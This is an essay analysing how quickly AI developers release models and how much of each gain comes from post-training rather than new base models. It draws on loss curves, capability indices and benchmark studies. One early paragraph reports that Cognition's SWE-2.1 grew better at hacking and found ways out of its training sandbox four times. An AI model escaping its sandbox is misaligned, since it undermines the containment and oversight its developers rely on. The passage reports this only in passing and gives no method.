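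Cognition attributes the gains to a wider range of training tasks and to controlling swings in the length of the model's rollouts, which had often destabilised training. The fix let Cognition train for many days on tasks that lasted from a few minutes to many hours. The company has not published how much compute the training used.

It also manages without a team of specialists. Since SWE-2 it has trained every level of reasoning effort in a single RL run, with the reward

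R = S − λC,

where S is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is a penalty that depends on the effort level. If an attempt succeeds at a cost of 2 units, it earns 0.9 when λ is 0.05 and only 0.4 when λ is 0.3. The model therefore learns to be brief at low effort and thorough at high effort. Specialists are one way to organise fast post-training, and evidently not the only one.

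Cognition had two projects under way at the same time. Twenty days before SWE-2.1, it released a small model based on Inkling-Small, from the American developer Thinking Machines. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that the model's score on FrontierCode 2.0 rose from 3.2% to 24.0%, about the same as the score of SWE-2, which is ten times larger. For this model, Cognition added an extra stage before RL, which it calls mid-training, so the gain did not come from RL alone.

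Faster rounds also carry risks. SWE-2.1 became much better at breaking into computer systems, and four times during training it found a new way out of the sandbox, the sealed environment where it trained. Cognition had set up an alarm for such escapes, and its researchers responded each time.

### How far this applies to closed developers

DeepSeek and Cognition show that a developer can release better models every two or three months for most of a year without pretraining a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more GPUs and staff, so they could presumably do the same. Lambert reports that the latest GPT models also merge specialists, which makes it more likely that OpenAI organises its work similarly.

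The costs carry over much less well. R1 was trained when RL was still cheap for every developer. Developers behind the frontier can also learn from stronger models, as Nvidia and Microsoft did, while a company with the strongest model can learn only from its own earlier models and has to pay for more of its own trial and error. The roughly $1 million that DeepSeek spent on a round of RL in early 2025 therefore doesn't indicate what OpenAI paid in 2026.

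Open reports also cannot show whether a closed developer reused its base model for a particular release. DeepSeek's version numbers would have misled anyone guessing from them, because V3.1 and V3.2 extended an old base model but V4.1-Flash had a new one.

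## Which releases had a new base model

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If they are right, about 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone, and OpenAI reused one base model across its frontier releases, as DeepSeek did publicly with V3. GPT-5.2 would be one of the models built on that base. On GDPval, a test made up of work tasks from 44 occupations, experts judged its output at least as good as a human expert's about 71% of the time.

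Kourabi and Patel made this claim only about OpenAI. They thought Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs. By their account, OpenAI had been having trouble with pretraining and had just fixed it.

They give no source for the claim about GPT-4o's base model. Patel had already made a narrower version of the claim, covering GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Lambert repeated it in a talk. Both statements therefore rely on the same firm's word.

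Between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, which considered whether o3 was GPT-4.5 with more post-training. The group thought this less likely, partly because it would have taken so much compute in so short a time. But it expected GPT-5 to use GPT-4.5's base or a new one of similar size, and to cost OpenAI around $2 billion in compute. If Kourabi and Patel are right, that forecast was wrong.

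### What OpenAI's loss figures show

The log-perplexities that Pachocki published in November 2026 can be used to check these guesses. A base model's log-perplexity (its "loss") is fixed before RL begins, and OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce it either, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Two products with the same base model should therefore have the same loss, even if their test scores differ.

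The figures below for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics model come from overfeed.news. Those for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. thezvi compared GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with earlier models on OpenAI's chart. The last column converts each loss into the probability that would produce it if the model gave every correct token the same probability.

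| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | about 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | about 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | about 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
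| Model behind recent mathematics results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, and o3's is 0.002 lower. OpenAI's pretraining progress between 2022 and early 2026 was slow, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year on average. Even at that rate, the loss would have fallen by about 0.020 in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, ten times the actual drop.

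The figures also rule out o3 being a post-trained GPT-4.5, since o3's loss is clearly higher. They rule out the same for GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had built GPT-5.2 on GPT-4.5's base, its loss should be near 0.876, but thezvi found little difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Raschka took the same chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. That is true of the chart as a whole, but most of the improvement lies at its two ends. Between GPT-4 and o3, two years apart, the loss fell by only about 0.01.

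### Why equal loss does not prove a shared base

Models with similar losses can have different base models. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by only about 0.006, but the two almost certainly have different base models because they split text into tokens differently. thezvi notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer and that GPT-4o moved to o200k. A developer chooses the tokenizer before pretraining, and the model learns from text split into those tokens.

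The change of tokenizer also makes the comparison less exact. Suppose one model splits "return x" into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69 per token. Another model treats the same text as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Both models gave the whole text the same probability, but the second appears twice as bad because its loss is averaged over one token instead of two. A developer can correct for this, but thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have done so. If it didn't, GPT-4o's base may be better than GPT-4's by more than 0.006. The problem shouldn't affect a comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 if they use the same tokenizer, as they would if they share a base.

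The 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 also needs an explanation, because an unchanged base model would have the same loss in both products. Rounding may account for the difference. OpenAI could also have continued pretraining the old base for a while, as DeepSeek did for V3.1 and V3.2. Kourabi and Patel describe such a stage at OpenAI, called mid-training, in which the company combines the data it has bought for different projects and trains on it. Much of that data is code, and OpenAI measures loss on code.

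It is also possible that OpenAI trained a new base model that was cheaper rather than better. With savings like those DeepSeek made on V4-Flash, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4o's quality with a smaller model that had nearly the same loss.

For o1 and o3, this seems unlikely. OpenAI would have had to train a new base model whose loss was within 0.002 of the old one's, in a year when its one known attempt at a better base changed the loss by 0.028. A larger new base, which Interconnects inferred from o3's running costs in December 2024, fits these figures even less well, because a larger model should predict text better. Patel's claim also agrees with OpenAI's figures, which were published separately, though Patel's sources were presumably at OpenAI or close to it.

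The case for the GPT-5 series is weaker. Several different base models could have a loss "close to GPT-4", and OpenAI had 19 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to train one. The loss does show that OpenAI had not shipped a much better base model by December 2025, which matters more for judging where the gains came from than whether every release used the same base model. If the base got cheaper but no better at predicting text, GPT-5.2's improvement still came mainly from later training and more answer-time compute.

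### GPT-4.5, the large base model that OpenAI set aside

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's big effort of the period to improve a model the older way, through pretraining. It worked as measured by loss, which fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o. At OpenAI's average pace, loss would have fallen by about 0.018 over those nine and a half months.

GPT-4.5 was much less impressive as a finished product. oaoage lists its score on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, as 137, compared with 149 for o3, which came out seven weeks later with a worse base. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 140. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4.5, since the other two models had reasoning RL and it did not. But OpenAI also had to choose which base to use for RL, and judging by GPT-5.2's loss, it seems to have stayed with the smaller, cheaper one through the end of 2025.

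GPT-4.5 also shows that a single release interval can be misleading. o3 followed it by 48 days, one of the shortest gaps in OpenAI's record up to then, but the gap doesn't reflect a fast round of post-training, because o3 did not start from GPT-4.5. OpenAI developed the two models in parallel, from different base models, and finished them at about the same time.

### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI's loss then began to drop quickly. Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the published values and let the data determine where the lines met, which was February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the calculation, so the faster pace does not depend on it.

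At the new pace, OpenAI would make up the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in about nine weeks.

The "seven times" figure is somewhat arbitrary, though. The slow line falls by about 0.07 over about three years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, and the two were released less than four months apart. Progress before 2026 therefore consisted of a large step at the beginning and then almost nothing, apart from GPT-4.5, rather than slow and steady improvement. The 2026 rate is far more than seven times that of the flat stretch, but no faster than the step to GPT-4.

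That pattern fits an explanation from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a reply to METR on the forum LessWrong. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud was ready in about March 2026, and OpenAI released it in April as GPT-5.5. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing. Once it solved the scaling problem, it could apply all the improvements together, then train several larger models in quick succession with compute it already had. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

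The average over the whole period supports gw. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced one of the big mathematics results. If that means its loss is about 0.76, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, or 0.04 a year. That rate is unremarkable for a company whose computing power was growing several-fold a year, but nearly all of the drop came in the last ten months, which is strange.

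But gw's evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had failed is a link to Kourabi and Patel's article, so it adds no independent support to their story. Spud also shouldn't get too much of the credit, because GPT-5.5's loss was only about as low as GPT-4.5's had been fourteen months before. On that reading, GPT-5.5 accounts for perhaps a fifth of the fall between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and most of the rest came after it. GPT-5.5 can't have delivered all the gains from two years of saved-up research, and the account depends heavily on the larger models that followed.

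GPT-5.5 probably also has a different base model from GPT-4.5, despite their similar losses. Brockman's description makes it hard to believe that OpenAI went back to GPT-4.5's base and gave it the reasoning RL it never had. More plausibly, the new research let OpenAI reach the same loss with a model it could afford to train further and sell widely, though OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

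It is less clear when the first new base model appeared. thezvi thinks the improvement began with GPT-5.3, whose coding version came out on 5 February, and METR's lines meet in the same month. If Spud was ready only in March, GPT-5.3 must have used either an intermediate base model or the old one with more pretraining. The same question applies to GPT-5.4, which came out in early March. The version numbers don't show which base model each release used, just as DeepSeek's didn't for V4.1-Flash.

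### Whether the fall could be an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart may come from how OpenAI took its measurements. thezvi doubts this but concedes that the held-out text is small, as OpenAI admits. Ord also pointed out that OpenAI measures loss on code, and newer models train on more code. A model could therefore improve sharply on this code while getting only a little better at predicting language in general.

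Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides a partial test. Ivanov took the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material. All of the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers. The three losses were closely correlated, so a base model with a lower loss on code usually had a lower loss on the other text too.

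This makes it unlikely that a shift towards code explains the whole fall in OpenAI's losses, although OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of open models did. Results on single datasets also agreed less closely than results on the mixtures, and OpenAI's codebase is a single source. The size of the fall is therefore less certain than its direction. Outsiders could resolve much of this uncertainty if OpenAI published the same 13 models' losses on ordinary text, corrected for tokenizer. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

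Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Developers now use coding agents for much of their work, and better agents could help researchers find and test improvements to pretraining. If OpenAI was instead working through a backlog, as gw suggests, the loss should fall more slowly once it has used up its saved ideas and spare compute, whereas improving research agents should keep the loss falling fast. The unreleased model from November has an even lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the slowdown had not begun by then. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in roughly five or six months.

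### Why capability scores did not jump as well

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not show a matching speedup in finished models, which might be expected if base models suddenly improved so much faster. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast around the introduction of reasoning models, and then kept to that rate. OpenAI's loss was flat in the year its scores sped up. When the loss fell sharply in a later year, the scores kept rising at much the same rate as before.

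On 5 December, METR proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which is summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Loss measures what a model can do without those extra tokens, while capability tests usually let it reason at length. METR calls this a hypothesis and says its note had less review than its normal reports.

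As a hypothetical example, suppose an older model solves 40% of a set of problems when it answers at once and 70% after long reasoning, while a model with a better base solves 55% and 74%. The gap is 15 points without reasoning but only 4 points with it, so a test that allows long reasoning would barely show the improvement in the base. The benefit of the new pretraining to users would also be limited, since they mostly get the reasoning version.

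A simpler explanation is possible that doesn't require such a difference. By 2026, OpenAI could no longer increase RL compute tenfold without adding much to its total compute. If RL was adding less to each new model than it had in 2025, and better base models were adding more, the two changes could roughly cancel out and leave the index rising at its old rate. On this view, the return of pretraining only kept OpenAI from slowing down. The published data can't confirm this, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL any of its 2026 models received.

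### Anthropic's base models

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan answered Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude in 2023. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

Anthropic released a sequence of models much like GPT-4o, o1 and o3. oaoage reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, though their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. ("Claude 3.6" is the popular name for the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.) Anthropic released all three within eight months, from June 2024 to February 2025. Kourabi and Patel credited Anthropic with gains from pretraining, which may well be true of other models, but these three show little sign of it.

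This is the same kind of evidence as for OpenAI, and it has the same weakness. Kaplan used the examples to show that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, and they serve that purpose whether the three Sonnets share one base model or have three equally good ones.

In 2026 Anthropic's base models improved too. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes three unreleased models on the chart, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. An explanation based only on OpenAI's troubles doesn't easily account for this, because Anthropic had no publicly known two-year failure to recover from. However, one model is not enough to establish a trend.

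The report also quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that people overestimate how much compute the company's models take. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used far less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the same figure to Kaplan.

AI Futures Project had expected OpenAI to use ten times that much, 10^27 operations, for GPT-5. In 2026, Anthropic made some of the world's best models with less computation than the largest training runs of 2025 had used.

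The figure means that a new base model need not take long to train. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in about a month and draw less power than Patel's upper limit for the Mythos run. This does not show that Anthropic pretrained a new base for each release, since a model built on an old base could also use fewer than 10^26 operations. But if a developer can train a frontier base model in a month or two instead of a year, the main reason to expect long intervals between new base models no longer applies.

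### What the base models imply for release intervals

OpenAI released six flagship models between September 2024 and December 2025, from o1-preview to GPT-5.2. All except GPT-4.5 are consistent with having a base model no better than GPT-4o's. OpenAI evidently made repeated, useful improvements without a better base, which fits well with the explanation that post-training shortened the intervals between releases.

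OpenAI's 2026 releases don't fit the same explanation. If new base models meant longer waits, OpenAI's intervals should have grown when its pretraining recovered. Instead, the median interval fell from 105 days for the six releases up to GPT-5.2, when its base models weren't improving, to 75 days for the five since, when they were.

Fast post-training still helps explain the short intervals. A developer that needed a year to post-train a new base model could not release GPT-6.2 in November from a base that was new that summer. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between April and September. Even if it had a new base only every six months, further rounds of post-training could have produced the releases in between, and post-training would still set the pace between new bases. OpenAI could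 also have trained bases more often by overlapping the runs, as gw suggests, which would make post-training one stage of a process that is fast throughout.

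## How much post-training adds to the same base model

Critics who call a new release "repackaging" may mean that the developer renamed weights it had already released, that it gave an old base model new post-training, or that the new model does only what its predecessor could already do, but in fewer attempts. A comparison can distinguish these claims only if it holds fixed the weights, the quality of the base model, or the amount of computation a model can use to answer.

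Developers sometimes sell the same weights under a new name. OpenAI did so openly with o3-pro, which is o3 set to reason for longer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3-pro scores 147.5 and o3 scores 147.1, a difference well inside the margin of error. The gain from o1 to o3 was about ten times as large.

Among OpenAI's flagships, GPT-5.1 looks most like a renamed model. It scored 149.6 on the index, while GPT-5, released 97 days earlier, scored 150. Similar scores don't show that the weights were the same, because OpenAI may have used that round of post-training to improve things the index doesn't measure, such as tone. GPT-5.2 followed 29 days later and scored 153.3.

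### From GPT-4o to o3

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 is close to an experiment with a fixed base model, because their losses are almost identical and OpenAI probably built both on the same base. Lorica (2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Those two scores come from AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the index, according to 凤凰网. Kaplan chose the example to argue against OpenAI's proposal that developers use loss to pace their development. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Epoch AI has no stake in that argument, and its public index shows a slightly smaller gain.

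| Model | Released | Epoch AI's index | 90% range | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 | 127 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 | |
| GPT-4o, updated | Nov 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0 to 131.2 | |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 | 149 |

The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is 18 points on Epoch AI's scale and 22 on Anthropic's. According to the formula behind Epoch AI's index, a model with GPT-4o's score should solve about 3% of the ARC-AGI puzzles, and one with o3's score should solve just under 60%. The actual results were 5% for GPT-4o and 53% for the released o3 at its medium setting.

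GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no reasoning RL, scored 137.6, a gain of about 9 points. Reasoning RL on the older base, together with the longer thinking it allowed, added twice as much.

Other post-training added much less. OpenAI updated GPT-4o itself in August and November 2024, and the model's score rose by 0.6 points in six months. Those updates may have been meant to improve conversation rather than test results. Even so, a new round of post-training doesn't guarantee a more capable model.

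The comparison with o3 has two weaknesses. OpenAI's loss figures cover only code, so o3's base could still be better than GPT-4o's at other kinds of text. o3 also generates far more text before it answers, so the 18 points include the effect of extra compute at answer time.

The first problem doesn't apply to DeepSeek's models from V3 to V3.2, because they all derive from one pretraining run. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scored 139.7. This 6.6-point difference probably understates what reasoning RL added, since V3 had already learned from an R1-series model. By December 2025, V3.2 had reached 146.5, a total gain of 13 points in 340 days, though some of that may have come from continued pretraining.

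When DeepSeek did pretrain a new base, its V4-Pro preview scored 149.2, less than 3 points above V3.2. The official version of the smaller V4-Flash scored 154.4 98 days later. DeepSeek presumably hadn't changed the base since the V4-Flash preview, so most of the new generation's gain seems to have come only after further post-training.

These cases show that many releases are the same base model with new post-training. That is a weak criticism of a release, because new post-training can make a model much better.

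### Open models with equally good bases

Estimating how much post-training usually adds takes more than a few pairs of models. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion weights. The study covers every reasoning model that has both a score on Epoch AI's index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on the machine.

Ivanov fitted a formula of this form:

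index score = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date, in years).

The coefficient b is negative because a lower loss goes with a higher score. The important coefficient is c, the yearly rise in scores among models whose bases predict text equally well. The estimate is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores.

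If two base models have the same loss, the formula predicts that a product built on one and released in January 2026 will score 6.9 points higher than a product built on the other and released in January 2025. Over the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. The predicted gain is 52% of that (95% interval 35% to 75%), so open-weight models would have improved about half as fast if their base models had stopped getting better at predicting text.

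The 52% covers more than reinforcement learning. The 6.9 points include everything that loss does not capture, such as distillation from stronger models and longer thinking at answer time. They could also include changes to pretraining that raise test scores without lowering the loss.

All 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump from a model like V3 to a model like R1. That makes it more relevant to point releases, which are mostly later rounds of post-training on models that can already reason. DeepSeek's record after R1 agrees with it. From R1 to V3.2, its score rose at 7.8 points a year. (DeepSeek's models are probably among the 19, so this is a check on whether the average describes one developer well, and not independent confirmation.)

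Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed developers. The estimate is also less stable in smaller samples. It changes noticeably when only one developer's models are used, although 52% stays within the error bars every time. A rough comparison is possible for OpenAI because its loss barely changed before 2026. Its score rose by 6.3 points between o3 and GPT-5.2, or about 9.5 a year, slightly above the top of Ivanov's range. The faster pace isn't surprising, since OpenAI had more money to spend on RL than any open developer.

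The estimate also explains why individual releases are hard to judge. At 6.9 points a year, a model released 75 days after its predecessor on an equally good base would score about 1.4 points higher, but Epoch AI's 90% ranges for recent models are mostly 3 to 6 points wide. Opus 4.7, for example, scored 155.9 against 155.0 for Opus 4.6, a difference too small to show whether the model improved slightly or not at all. Over a full year, the gain of 6.9 points would be larger than the width of most of these ranges.

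### How much comes from longer thinking

Reasoning models write much longer answers than their predecessors, so perhaps most of the apparent gain from better training comes from more computation per question. This is a stronger argument for sceptics than the fact that the models share a base model. Developers pay for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use.

One can test this by estimating how a reasoning model would score if its answers were as short as its predecessor's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet suits this test because its loss is nearly the same as that of the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the newer model scored about 34 points higher than the older one when it could reason at length. With answers as short as the older model's, it would have led by only about 6 points. The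 other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, about 9 points of the 24-point gain remain when the answers compared are equally long. On a mock version of the AIME, about 4 of 49 points remain. The AIME split is probably too extreme, because it assumes that each doubling of length adds the same number of points, which can't hold for scores close to zero. Still, longer answers account for more than half the gain on each of the three tests.

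This is strong evidence about the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Training still mattered, because a developer can't get the same result just by asking an older model to write 30 times as much. RL teaches the model to use those extra tokens well. Since the gain depends on both the longer answer and the training, any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary.

What happened afterwards matters more for release intervals. If each new reasoning model beats the last only by using more reasoning tokens, the gains should disappear when both get the same token budget.

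### Successive releases on the same token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and with GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave every model the same prompts and tools, the same limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and the same total budget for each task.

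Each attempt had a generous budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Models could also submit new answers after their first, but they learned whether each answer was right in only one of the experiment's two versions. Each model made five attempts per task in each version.

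The tests covered command-line work (Terminal-Bench), repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), research-level mathematics (FrontierMath), medical conversations (HealthBench) and expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam). The team added older results from 71 hacking exercises, which ten models had attempted under similar rules.

They then separated three ways a newer model might be better. It might solve tasks that earlier models could not, for which they required at least two successful attempts to rule out luck. It might need fewer tokens for the tasks it solves. Or it might solve them more consistently.

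| Test | Solves more of the tasks | Needs fewer tokens | Succeeds more consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Yes, slightly | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| HealthBench | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

With the same token budget, newer models solved more of the tasks than older ones on all six tests, and on four of the tests they used fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. The gains therefore did not come only from longer reasoning.

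The SWE-Bench Pro results support the sceptics most. Newer models solved few tasks there that earlier models hadn't, and the estimated effect was about a seventh of the one on Terminal-Bench. The newer models mainly became more consistent on tasks that earlier models had also solved. Reasoning RL should work well for software repair, so it's notable that a year of releases made so few more problems solvable. This may be partly because the models averaged 67% on this test, and the remaining tasks may be unusually hard or badly specified.

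McFadyen and colleagues estimate one overall effect of model generation for each test, so their analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came with each release. Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of that, but it doesn't hold the token budget fixed.

| Model | Released | Index | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 7.0 |
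| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 153.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 156.5 | 3.2 |

Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 came out in between, so the first gain in each series covers two releases. All four gains are larger than the pace of 6.9 points a year would produce over the same time. This could mean that something besides post-training contributed, or that these two companies are better at post-training than most open developers.

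Models compared at the same token budget may also have different base models. GPT-5.4 probably had a better base than GPT-5.2, so comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 is the cleaner test of post-training. Equal token budgets don't mean equal computation either, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each token. The FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

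Tests with small token budgets can also hide part of the difference between an old model and a new one, which counts against the sceptics. Raising the FrontierMath budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on average, but the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than the rest.

OpenAI's "pro" versions, which get more compute per answer, show a similar trend. On Epoch AI's index, the pro version outscored the standard one by 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 points for GPT-5.4, and 3.0 points for GPT-5.5. If each pair shares the same weights, as o3 and o3-pro do, newer models gain more from the extra compute. Each difference is small relative to its margin of error, so the trend is only suggestive.

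### New ability, or the same ability in fewer attempts

Post-training could add less than even a real gain at a fixed budget suggests. If, as Raschka puts it, post-training lets a model access knowledge from pretraining, perhaps the base model could already solve the same problems but rarely did.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then

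pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Take two problems, A and B. A base model solves each of them 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 60% of the time but never solves B, because training has steered it towards methods that don't work on B. Averaged over the two problems, the results are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

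The RL-trained model solves far more problems than the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more when each gets a hundred. RL has made the model much more useful while narrowing the set of problems it can ever solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared open base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained versions did better when given a single attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, by contrast, could bring in methods from a stronger model.

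*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, answers that the training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and took steps to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak and smallest where it was already good.

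Both results can be right if RL first makes existing solutions more reliable and extends the model's range only when it continues for long enough on unfamiliar problems. But ProRL started from a model that had already learned from R1's solutions, so it doesn't show what RL can add to a base model with no post-training. Both studies also used far less RL than a frontier developer would, so neither is a reliable guide to GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6.

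McFadyen and colleagues offer some evidence from frontier models, though they compared successive releases rather than a base model with its trained version. They used each model's total budget either for one long attempt or for ten shorter ones. If newer models mainly do in one attempt what older ones did in several, older models should benefit more from the split, and they did on all five main tests. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

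So newer models do solve in one attempt some problems that used to take several, but that can't be the full explanation. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget across ten attempts raised the average score by less than 3 points, so it solved few of the problems that a single long attempt had missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, where each question has a short answer, ten attempts raised the score from 42% to 61%.

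The finding that newer models solve additional tasks is hard to interpret because older models may already have solved some of those tasks occasionally. The comparisons of which model first solved a task used five attempts and counted the task as solved only after at least two successes. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would meet that threshold only about 8% of the time, while one with a 60% chance would meet it 91% of the time.

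If an older model could do a task only now and then and a newer one did it more often, the improvement would usually look like a new ability. Finding out whether the older model succeeded rarely or never would take hundreds of attempts per task, which would be very expensive at millions of tokens per attempt.

On long tasks, the distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it a new ability becomes less important. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to go right, and the model cannot recover from a mistake. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of the time. With a hundred attempts, the weaker model would still have a fair chance of succeeding at least once. If the task has 100 steps, the better model finishes 37% of the time, and the weaker one would need about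 five billion attempts for each success. Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can therefore let it finish tasks that the old model could not finish in any practical number of attempts.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can pick out the successful one. A programmer can do that with a good set of tests, and a mathematician can with a proof checker, but a patient who gets ten different answers to a medical question cannot. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most steeply on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

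The argument that new models only solve the same problems in fewer attempts is therefore most convincing for short problems with checkable answers, which is where Yue and colleagues found base models catching up. It is much less convincing for the long tasks that developers now advertise, because a model that succeeds at them once in a thousand attempts is of no use.

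## Whether capabilities rose faster, or only in smaller steps

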